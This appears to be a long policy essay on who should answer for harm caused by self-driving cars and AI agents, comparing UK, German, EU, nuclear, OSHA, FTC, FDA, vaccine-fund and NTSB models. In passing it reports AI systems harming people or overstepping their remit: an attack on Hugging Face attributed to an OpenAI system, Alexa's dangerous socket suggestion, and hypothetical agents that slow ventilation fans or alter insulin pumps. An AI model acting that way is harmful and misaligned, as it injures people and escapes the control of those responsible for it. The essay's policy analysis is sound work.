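A vehicle that needs no responsible person inside must also have a licensed operator, which the Act calls a "no-user-in-charge operator". The operator has to notice and deal with problems during a journey, and it looks after maintenance and insurance, much as a bus company does. Running such a vehicle without a licensed operator is a crime, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

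#### The person in the driving seat

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. While the software drives, the person behind the wheel is the "user-in-charge", and the UK Parliament has made that person immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The user is still responsible for things like insurance, children's seat belts and unpaid tolls, and must stay awake and fit to take over.

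Suppose a car runs into fog on a motorway and gives its user ten seconds to take control. The car must keep driving safely during that time, and the user keeps the immunity. The car then gives a second alert, and from then on the user is normally responsible for the driving. If the user has fainted, the car must still respond safely, perhaps by stopping. If it doesn't, the user keeps the immunity for any offence that results.

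These rules settle who is criminally responsible if a car crashes two seconds after an alert, which is unclear in much of the United States. They also protect a user who takes over just before an unavoidable collision, if they then drive as carefully as a competent driver would. But anyone who claims the immunity generally has to prove that the software was driving and that the time to take over had not run out. A minister told the UK Parliament that insurers will likewise need time-stamped data from the car to work out who is liable.

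#### A crash in Leeds

Suppose that in 2029 a driverless taxi in Leeds turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's pelvis. The software company, which is the authorised self-driving entity, had released an update that made its cars worse at detecting cyclists in low sun. The taxi firm, which is the licensed operator, had left one of the cameras dirty. A passenger was reading in the back.

The passenger owes nothing. The taxi's insurer pays the cyclist under a 2018 Act, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, though she may receive less if she was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the software company and the taxi firm. The three may argue about the camera for years, but the cyclist will already have been paid.

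The government can order both companies to hand over information and to produce employees for questioning, including those who work abroad. A company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds what it has to provide, commits a crime. So does anyone who destroys information to keep it from the government, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act adds a more serious offence if the hidden danger later kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise, by comparison, paid about $2.1 million in penalties for the information it left out.

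The UK Parliament also created a separate role for inspectors who investigate the causes of accidents without assigning blame, as the NTSB does in the United States. They could recommend a better way to test updates, and the government could suspend every taxi of the same type until the software company fixed the fault.

The scheme is weaker if the taxi firm sent the camera to a local garage that recalibrated it badly. The Institute of the Motor Industry has complained that the government's draft safety principles set no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate these vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

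#### Most of the scheme has not started

The UK government cannot authorise any automated vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposes that these vehicles should drive as safely as a "careful and competent" human. That is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought it was still too low for a machine that never gets tired. Companies replied that nobody has defined a higher standard or knows how to measure one.

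The statement was still a draft in late November 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no company had completed even the first stage in London by September. That month, Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers there under the ordinary rules for private hire cars. Each car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible even while the software drives. This arrangement has some of the same risks as Uber's test car in Tempe. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) found in October that nobody had yet launched a fully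 driverless passenger service in Europe. Britain's scheme therefore looks sound as written, but no real crash has tested it.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. It builds on an older rule that makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, strictly liable for the injuries it causes. When the vehicle drives itself, this liability is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property, twice the usual limits. A victim who has lost more than that must prove that somebody was at fault to recover the rest.

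The keeper also has to appoint a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get round a parked lorry. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time.

Britain gives the equivalent job to a company. In Germany, a specific person has to respond when a vehicle gets stuck, but that person could also become a new moral crumple zone. German law reduces this danger by making the keeper's insurance cover the supervisor too. If the Leeds crash had happened in Leipzig, the taxi firm would have been the keeper, and its insurer would have paid the cyclist whether or not a supervisor had made a mistake.

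### How nuclear law channels claims

Nuclear law goes further by protecting everyone except the named party from claims, which lawyers call channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for a nuclear accident. Victims cannot sue the company that designed the reactor or the one that supplied a faulty valve. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and the courts of one country normally hear all the claims.

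Since 2022, the convention has required member countries to make operators liable for at least €700 million. Many of these countries have also agreed to add public money, which brings the total to at least €1.5 billion. If an accident costs more than the money available, the victims bear the remaining losses unless their country has set a higher limit or its government provides more money.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves a similar result differently. Victims may still have a claim against a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers the damages no matter who is liable. In a serious enough accident, the companies must also give up most of their defences, so their liability is strict in practice. Each large plant has $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, raising the total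 to about $16 billion. Beyond that, the Act commits Congress to considering further compensation but guarantees victims no particular sum.

Japan set no limit on the operator's liability, but after the 2011 Fukushima accident the operator, Tepco, could not have paid on its own. The government advanced money through a special fund, and compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen. The victims knew from the start whom to claim from. Thousands of people also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had designed and built the reactors, but Japanese courts rejected their claims because the law directed all liability to Tepco.

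In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have strict and exclusive liability, up to a limit, for events that cause or could easily have caused a catastrophe. They would also have to carry insurance for this liability.

The American fund works because more than ninety reactors share the cost. It would be hard to copy for AI because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Ten developers would each have to promise $1.6 billion to match it. A limit on liability also weakens a company's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, just as a lack of money to pay for them does.

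### The European list of defendants

A strict rule is of limited use if the party it names is on another continent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive therefore gives an injured person a series of possible defendants:

1. The manufacturer of the product, or of a defective component such as an AI model inside it, wherever the company is based.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the company that imported the product, or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.
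3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, the company that stores and ships the product there.
4. If the victim cannot identify any of these in the EU, a distributor that fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. Some online marketplaces count as distributors for this purpose.

Suppose a robot lawnmower from South Korea cuts a child's foot in Ghent. Because a Dutch company imported the mower, the family can sue that company without going to court in Seoul. The company can then try to recover the damages from the manufacturer.

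The list works less well for software, which nobody needs to ship. A brewery in Belgium could rent an AI agent that saves electricity directly from a Canadian developer's website, with no importer, warehouse or shop involved. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and will require the same for high-risk systems, but the brewery's agent may be neither. A driver injured by bad air at the brewery could still sue the Canadian developer, but might have to enforce the judgment in Canada.

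### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy, but it does not name anyone who must answer for that harm. A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that its system did not cause it, or that someone else was more to blame. The statute does not impose strict liability, require insurance, or give any public body a duty to investigate.

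It also doesn't address how to divide responsibility among several companies, as Srinivasan points out. Suppose a travel company's agent hands a booking to a second company's agent, which asks a third company's agent to check the customer's passport details. The agents choose one another while they work, so no person approved that combination. If the customer loses a $6,000 trip, each company can blame the other two without mentioning the agents' autonomy.

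Srinivasan suggests three rules that legislators could choose from. They could make all the developers jointly liable, divide the loss in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the delegating agent is mainly responsible. The first two need a record of what passed between the agents, because otherwise a court can't tell which agent went wrong.

### Joint liability in numbers

The choice between the first two rules matters most when one of the companies is insolvent. Suppose three companies cause a $10 million loss. The first has 50% of the fault, the second 30% and the third 20%, and the first is insolvent.

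If each firm pays only for its own share, as in Florida, the second pays $3 million, the third pays $2 million, and the victim receives $5 million. Under joint liability, the victim can demand the whole $10 million from either solvent firm. The two firms then normally split the missing $5 million in proportion to their fault, 30 to 20, so the second pays another $3 million and the third another $2 million.

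California has mixed the two rules since 1986. In most cases based on fault, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but pay only their own share for pain and suffering. If $6 million of the loss is financial, the victim recovers all of that and half of the other $4 million:

| Rule | First firm pays | Second firm bears | Third firm bears | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $0 | $3m | $2m | $5m |
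| Joint liability | $0 | $6m | $4m | $10m |
| California's mixture | $0 | $4.8m | $3.2m | $8m |

Under joint liability, the third firm pays twice its share here and would pay the whole $10 million if the second firm also failed. That can seem unfair to the third firm, but otherwise the victim, who was not at fault, would bear the shortfall. The third firm also had a chance to find out whether its partners were insured, which the victim usually did not. The EU directive makes companies jointly liable for this kind of harm, but large companies may then refuse to work with small ones.

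### Whom should the law name for AI agents?

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, applies the British idea to AI agents by sorting them into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, the user supervises closely and bears most of the liability. As the agent decides more for itself, liability moves towards the developer, which is sensible because people can only prevent what they control.

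The British government authorises a self-driving car before anyone rides in it, and the car has a fixed list of things it may do. A letting agency, by contrast, can switch off its AI agent's approval step at any time and so raise the agent's autonomy by a level or two. If the agent then caused harm, a court would have to work out who controlled what at the time, which is the kind of argument that naming a party in advance is supposed to avoid.

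A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes the simpler rule that whoever runs an AI model should answer for what it does as if they had done it themselves. OpenAI would answer for the attack on Hugging Face, and someone who ran a DeepSeek model at home would answer for what that model did. The proposal also covers criminal liability, which several commenters thought went too far. One argued that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the stitches, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten the victim.

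A better argument for the proposal also came from the comments. If companies are liable only when they are careless, they have a reason not to look for dangers in their models, because what they find could later be used to show that they knew. If they had to pay whether or not they were careless, looking would not add to their liability.

It is still not obvious which company should pay. In the brewery case, the developer of the underlying model knows the most about how it behaves but hasn't considered its use in beer cellars, while the brewery knows its cellar but nothing about the model. The firm that rents out the agent knows something about both, and could have made the agent ask before changing any ventilation. I would choose that firm for those reasons, but it probably has the least money of the three.

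Naming one party can also give the others less reason to be careful. A single company that bears the whole loss has good reason to buy a precaution like the warehouse monitoring system. But if only the developer can build the precaution, naming the warehouse company achieves little unless the developer can be made to pay part of the loss. British insurers can recover what they pay out from whoever was responsible for a crash, so the garage and the software company still have a reason to be careful. The Paris Convention mostly rules this out, letting an operator recover only from a person who caused the damage on purpose or a company that agreed by contract to be liable.

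A named party also needs enough money to pay compensation. Britain therefore refuses to authorise a vehicle unless the company behind it is financially sound, which keeps out some small firms as well as reckless ones. Compulsory insurance is an alternative, but it works only if insurers will sell the cover, and many American insurers have been adding exclusions for generative AI. The EU directive offers small software suppliers some relief by letting a manufacturer agree by contract not to recover from them the compensation it has paid.

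It is harder to name one answerable party for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may earn nothing from a copy and can't switch it off. If the law names the developer, it may discourage free releases that are useful to many people. If it names whoever runs the model, the victim may end up suing a student who can't pay. Commenters on the forum post expected shrewder users to avoid liability by setting up a company with no assets to run the model.

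Finally, the law has to define the activity before it can name an answerable party. This is fairly easy for a nuclear plant, which is licensed and has a fenced site. Britain needed a four-year legal review to do it for self-driving vehicles, and if a car just misses the legal test for self-driving, its driver is still responsible for everything. A law for AI agents that control safety equipment would have to specify whether a cellar fan counts as safety equipment. If it didn't count, the injured delivery driver would again have to prove that somebody was careless.

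## Can general duties, lead regulators and compensation funds cover the rest?

A law has to define an activity before it can assign responsibility for it, and no legislature can list every job people will give an AI agent. Governments already have ways of dealing with harms that nobody listed. A law can impose a duty broad enough to cover them, or put one regulator in charge when two might each leave a case to the other. An insurer or a fund can pay victims before anyone has worked out who was at fault, and investigators can look for causes without waiting for a lawsuit.

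### General duties

American workplace safety law consists mostly of specific standards, on subjects such as ladders and lead dust. It also has a general duty clause, which requires every employer to keep its workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously harm employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, relies on the clause when no standard fits. A federal appeals court called the clause a "gap-filler" in a decision published by FindLaw.

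Robots are one such gap, because OSHA has no standard written for them. In November 2026 NIOSH, the government's workplace safety research institute, asked the public which hazards of humanoid robots matter most, but it proposed no new rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026).

Suppose that an AI agent directs humanoid robots in a furniture warehouse and sends one down an aisle where people are stacking shelves. The robot drops a wardrobe on a worker's foot. To penalise the employer under the clause, OSHA has to prove four things, which Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* sets out:

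1. The employer failed to remove a hazard that threatened its own employees.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard, or any reasonable person would have.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. The employer had a feasible way to correct it.

A falling wardrobe can clearly do serious harm, and the employer could have kept robots out of occupied aisles. It is harder to prove that the hazard was recognised. If OSHA describes the hazard as heavy machines moving among people, every warehouse operator recognises it. If OSHA describes it as an agent misreading a stock list, perhaps nobody had thought of it, unless the company's files contain reports of near misses. The clause also protects only the employer's own staff, so OSHA could not use it if the wardrobe had landed on a customer, or against the company that developed the agent.

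#### Heat at work

OSHA has the longest record of using the clause against heat. NIOSH first recommended a heat standard in 1972. OSHA proposed one in 2024 but had not adopted it by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Regulation of Employee Exposure to Heat* (2026). *Republicans Try to Smother OSHA Heat Standard Under General Duty Clause* (Barab, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to stop OSHA from issuing a standard substantially similar to the proposed one.

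OSHA's proposal, *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings*, counts at least 348 heat citations under the clause between 1986 and 2023, or about nine a year. A campaign that began in April 2022 had led to 5,038 inspections, 56 citations and 736 warning letters by June 2024. Many of the workplaces may have been safe, so the low number of citations does not by itself show that the clause failed. OSHA also credits the campaign with removing nearly 1,400 workers from dangerous heat by the end of 2024. But inspectors sent about 13 letters for every citation, and OSHA can send a letter when it believes there is a hazard but can't prove all four points.

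The case of a 60-year-old roofer who died from complications of heat stroke in 2012 shows why proof is difficult. In 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals, threw out the citation against his employer, partly because the heat index on the day he fell ill had not reached the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart. The commission complained that the general duty clause had become a "gotcha" that often leaves employers confused about their duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted that passage in its comments on the heat proposal.

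OSHA accepts part of this criticism. It has to establish a hazard only once when it writes a standard, but under the clause it must prove the hazard again in each case, largely through expert witnesses. However, Safety+Health reports that a new standard typically takes five to 12½ years. By then, a standard for AI agents would probably describe systems no longer in use. The clause can work for hazards without a standard if the remedy is clear enough. According to Mondaq's *Workplace Violence and Heat Stress*, the commission has consistently upheld citations over workplace violence, including assaults by patients in psychiatric hospitals.

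Enforcement is weak even when OSHA has a good case. In the 2018 fiscal year, it issued around 900 citations under the clause, about 1.5% of all violations. The number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in January 2026 (Haynes Boone, *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*). An employer that appeals doesn't have to pay the fine or fix the hazard while the appeal is pending, and for part of 2025 the commission had no members at all (Investigate Midwest, *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows*, 2025). The Senate confirmed one member in October 2025, but the commission needs two for a quorum (Young and Joyce, *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, 2025). OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for May 2026* (2026) lists the same 36 pending cases at the start and end of the month.

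An agency can also narrow a general duty without Congress. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposed to stop applying the clause to risks that are inseparable from certain jobs, such as stunt work or performing with killer whales. OSHA expected the change to affect only about 500 employers. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* (2025) reported that worker advocates feared it could also weaken enforcement against hazards like heat.

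The clause therefore creates a duty to prevent harm and gives OSHA a reason to investigate, but it does not compensate anyone. The warehouse worker would claim on the employer's workers' compensation insurance, and a customer would have to sue.

#### Consumer products in the European Union

Since December 2024, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) has placed a general duty on companies to sell consumers only safe products. It applies to non-food products that have no specific EU safety rules and, where such rules exist, to the risks they don't cover, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU general product safety*.

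*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an American incident that shows why a general safety duty might matter for AI. In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch the exposed prongs with a penny. The speaker had no electrical fault, so a rule about wiring would not have helped. In Europe, companies assessing a product's safety must now consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", according to the regulation text in Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment*. A regulator could argue that this includes a speaker's dangerous suggestions.

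The manufacturer has to investigate complaints and accidents, and report any accident in which its product kills or seriously injures someone. If it recalls the product, it must normally offer customers a choice between at least two remedies, such as a repair and a refund. A family whose child got an electric shock would still need another law, such as the Product Liability Directive, to claim damages.

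European companies get more notice of what the law requires than American employers do under the general duty clause, because a product that meets the relevant European standards counts as safe for the risks those standards cover. But a new kind of AI product may have no standard yet.

National authorities sent 4,671 alerts about dangerous products through the EU's shared warning system in 2025, more than double the number in 2022, and reported 5,794 follow-up actions (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). Over half of the alerts concerned cosmetics and toys (European Commission, *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025*, 2026), which have their own EU safety rules. These totals are therefore of little use for estimating how often the general duty covers what specific rules miss.

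The regulation's main weakness for AI agents is its scope. It covers products that consumers are likely to use, but the brewery rents its agent as a business. It is also less clear that standalone software counts as a product under the regulation than under the Product Liability Directive, which mentions software explicitly.

#### Unfair practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices by most businesses, whether they sell products or services. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. An FTC case can therefore proceed without a law on AI, as can California's nuisance suit against OpenAI.

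In December 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters in hundreds of shops. The system produced thousands of false matches, and according to the FTC, staff in one shop searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. It paid no fine, and the settlement gave the girl no compensation.

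Companies have also complained about poor notice here. After hackers stole payment details from more than 619,000 customers of the Wyndham hotel group, Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2015, because the company had fair notice that the general test could apply to its conduct. In 2018 another appeals court overturned an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. A company can therefore break the general duty without breaking any detailed rule, but the FTC's orders must be specific.

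The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It used to win refunds for consumers in court, returning $11.2 billion in five years, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the US Supreme Court held that the statute it relied on did not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower procedure, but it has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An unintended error by an AI agent will seldom meet that test.

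A general duty also depends heavily on who enforces it. In 2024 the FTC barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order.

### Choosing a lead regulator

A general duty is of little use if two regulators each expect the other to enforce it. The FDA faced a version of this problem internally, because it reviews drugs, devices and biological products such as vaccines in separate centres. Since 1990 it has assigned any "combination product", which joins two of these types, to the centre responsible for the product's "primary mode of action". This is the action that contributes most to the intended treatment.

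A drug-coated stent is the standard example. The stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open, and the drug on its surface helps to stop the artery from narrowing again. If the manufacturer is unsure which centre should review it, the formal procedure works as follows:

1. The manufacturer sends the FDA's Office of Combination Products a request of no more than 15 pages. It describes what the stent and the drug each do, and recommends a lead centre.
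2. The office checks within five working days that the request is complete.
3. Within 60 days of accepting the request, the office names the lead centre. If it misses the deadline, the manufacturer's recommendation takes effect.
4. A manufacturer that disagrees has 15 days to ask the office to reconsider, and the office has 15 days to reply.

The mesh provides the product's primary action, so the device centre leads and consults the drug centre. If the office can't tell which action is primary, it looks for a centre that already handles combination products with similar safety questions. If there is none, it chooses the centre with the most expertise in the product's most important safety questions.

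The FDA approved the first drug-coated stent in the United States, Cypher, in April 2003, about ten months after the manufacturer applied. By October, doctors and others had sent the agency more than 290 reports of blood clots in patients with the stent. A clot might have come from the metal, the coating or the way a surgeon placed the stent, but the agency knew who should lead the inquiry without first having to determine the cause.

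The weak point is the word "primary". A French company, Prevor, makes a liquid that washes chemicals off the skin and also neutralises them. In 2009 Prevor asked the FDA to treat it as mainly a device because most of the benefit came from washing, but the FDA treated it as mainly a drug. A federal judge rejected the FDA's reasoning in 2012 and again in 2014. The 60-day deadline led to a quick answer, but the dispute over that answer lasted about five years.

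#### Could this work for an AI agent?

Suppose an AI agent looks after people who live alone. It adjusts each user's insulin pump and pays the household bills, using the same diary for both. It wrongly concludes that one user has gone on holiday, cancels the electricity and changes the pump's settings. The FDA could be responsible for the pump and the FTC for the bills. Under a rule like the one for stents, the FDA would probably lead because the medical job matters more, and would consult the FTC about the payments.

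The method works much less well for a general-purpose agent, whose main job depends on the customer and may change every week. The rule's second test, which picks the regulator with expertise in the most serious danger, would be easier to apply. For example, the workplace regulator would lead for an agent that controls ventilation, even if the customer had bought it to save electricity.

Having one agency lead another also raises a legal problem. The FDA's centres belong to one agency and apply largely the same statute, but the FDA can't enforce the FTC's laws. Congress would have to authorize the lead agency either to use the other agency's powers or to order it to act. And a rule for dividing work between regulators doesn't help with a case outside the powers of both.

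The deadline may be the best part to copy, since it means that somebody is in charge after 60 days. That would be too long after an accident, though. In the brewery case, for example, the agent's developer deletes its records after 30 days. A version for accidents might give agencies three days to agree on a leader and, if they can't, default to the agency that received the first report.

A lead regulator helps prevent and investigate harm, but it does not pay victims. Under the *Riegel* decision, the FDA's full approval of a device can even stop victims from suing its maker.

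### Paying first and settling fault later

In the imagined crash in Leeds, the taxi's insurer paid the cyclist first, then tried to recover the money from the companies at fault. The insurer had to pay her under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which applies when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat.

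Suppose the insurer pays an injured pedestrian £300,000, which the pedestrian keeps whether or not the insurer recovers any of it. If the insurer can prove that a faulty update caused the crash, it recovers up to that amount from the software company. If everyone took care and the software was not legally defective, the insurer recovers nothing and spreads the loss across its customers' premiums.

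Under the Act, the insurer doesn't have to pay for damage to the vehicle itself, and its liability for other property is capped at £1.2 million per accident. Its policy can also exclude the owner's injuries if the owner altered the software or failed to install an update that they knew was critical for safety. In that case, the insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian, but it can recover the money from the owner.

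These rules have been in force since April 2021, but nobody has received a payment under them because the government has not approved any vehicle as self-driving. They also depend on compulsory insurance, which does not exist for AI agents that pay refunds or control fans. British drivers have had to carry insurance for injuries to others since 1930, so the 2018 Act only had to extend a system that already covered almost every car.

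#### The American vaccine programme

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays injured people from a fund. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several manufacturers out of the business, and Congress feared shortages. Since 1988, an injured person has had to seek compensation from the government before suing a manufacturer. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25 per dose.

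Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries that can follow each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a patient's shoulder injury begins within 48 hours of a flu injection, for example, and meets the table's other conditions, the programme presumes that the injection caused it. Someone whose injury isn't on the table has to prove causation with medical evidence. A specialised court decides claims. The programme usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as the claim was reasonable.

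By early 2025 the US vaccine court had decided about 25,000 claims and compensated about 12,000 of them, at a total cost of roughly $5.4 billion. The main failure has been delay. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Part of the delay came from more than 5,000 claims that vaccines caused autism, which the court rejected in its test cases. Congress also capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and had not raised the cap by 2025.

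The separate federal fund for Covid-19 vaccines shows how much a fund's rules matter. Claimants have only one year to apply, must meet a high standard of proof, and cannot appeal to a court. By mid-2025 the fund had received about 14,000 claims and paid fewer than 100. Someone with a valid claim may be little better off than someone with nobody to sue.

The vaccine programme compensates injured people and leaves prevention mostly to the FDA. It also weakens one incentive to prevent harm, because the US Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that patients who reject the programme's decision cannot sue a manufacturer over a vaccine's design. The programme doesn't usually investigate why a particular dose injured someone, because compensation doesn't depend on the answer.

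#### A fund for harms from AI agents

Haykel considers a similar no-fault scheme for AI agents. An injured person would need to show only that the harm occurred and belonged to a category the fund covers, such as an unauthorised payment. The delivery driver at the brewery would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless. But the fund would need its own list of harms, and a new kind of harm might not be on it. The vaccine table is possible because doctors have studied a small number of products for decades, while an AI agent can fail in far more ways.

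For the same reason, nobody knows how much money such a fund would need. Haykel suggests starting with pilot schemes in narrow fields, such as agents that handle money. The federal government could also set up an incident reporting programme, which would supply data for estimating a fund's costs.

A voluntary fund might also lose its safest members. Suppose ten developers join and pay equal contributions. Five each cause $1 million of harm a year, and the other five each cause $5 million. The fund has to raise $30 million a year, or $3 million from each developer. The safer five would save money by leaving and paying for their own harm, and the contribution for the rest would then rise to $5 million.

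If membership is compulsory, equal contributions give each developer less reason to be careful. In a fund with ten members, a developer that causes an extra $1 million of harm pays only a tenth of it. The fund can reduce this problem by charging more to developers with bad records or by recovering money from those at fault. Haykel points to the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the company.

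New Zealand has avoided having to decide which physical injuries to list. Since 1974, a public scheme has covered almost everyone injured in an accident there, whatever the cause. In return, they generally cannot sue for compensation. The delivery driver would receive medical treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings without anyone asking whether AI was involved. But the scheme doesn't cover purely financial losses, and it gives an AI developer abroad no reason to fix its agent.

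#### Compulsory insurance

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. It compares this with car insurance, which guarantees victims minimum protection and can reward careful drivers with lower premiums. An insurer could similarly charge less for an AI agent that meets a safety standard. Compulsory cover would also help people harmed by a small company that could not pay compensation itself.

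But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If the brewery and the developer both took reasonable care and the agent isn't legally a product, neither they nor their insurers owe the driver anything. Weil and colleagues therefore combine compulsory insurance with strict liability for some harms from AI. Britain's 2018 Act solves the same problem by making the insurer itself liable.

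Governments would also have to deal with insurers' new AI exclusions. A law could forbid insurers to use them against injured third parties, but it can't easily force an insurer to sell a policy that it doesn't know how to price. Insurers may not have enough money to cover the largest risks, whatever premiums they charge. Weil and colleagues mention possible damages of hundreds of billions of dollars if an AI system that controls critical infrastructure fails. For uninsurable catastrophes, they propose larger punitive damages, which courts might impose after "near misses", so that a company pays for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

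### Investigating without assigning blame

An insurer or a fund can pay every victim without learning why an AI agent went wrong. In American transport, a separate body, the NTSB, investigates the causes of accidents. It found fault with both Uber and its operator in Tempe. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It invites manufacturers and operators to contribute their technical knowledge, but excludes lawyers and insurers from the investigation.

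Congress has barred the board's conclusions from being used as evidence in lawsuits over damages. This gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes from investigators and lets the board discuss several causes without deciding how much each party should pay. Victims may still use the factual records the investigators collect.

The NTSB has made more than 15,000 safety recommendations since 1967, and reports that recipients have adopted over 80% of them. The board's main weakness is that nobody has to follow its recommendations. After a fatal collision between two trains in Connecticut in 1969, it recommended technology that stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal. Congress made this compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020. By the board's count, the technology could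 have prevented more than 300 deaths in the meantime.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" on this model in 2016. The United States has since tried something close to it for hacking with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and brought together government officials and experts from private companies. The board found in its third report, in 2024, that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into the email accounts of senior American officials. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, its members had other jobs, and some worked for companies with an interest in its findings. In January 2025 the government dismissed all its members while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American phone networks.

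An AI board would need stronger legal protection than that, permanent staff, and the power to enter a developer's offices and preserve records. METR's researchers learned a lot about the attack on Hugging Face in six days, but OpenAI had chosen to let them in.

The hardest part to design may be the rule for when an investigation starts. The NTSB knows when an aircraft has crashed, but an accident in a beer cellar looks like a ventilation problem until someone reads the agent's log. If the board could investigate only "AI accidents", somebody would have to establish the cause before it could start. It would make more sense to let the board investigate any serious harm in which an AI system might have played a part, and to let workplace inspectors and hospitals refer cases to it. The board could then find out why the brewery's agent slowed the fans and warn other breweries that rent the same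 agent. The driver might use the board's factual records in court, but would still need a law that made somebody pay compensation.
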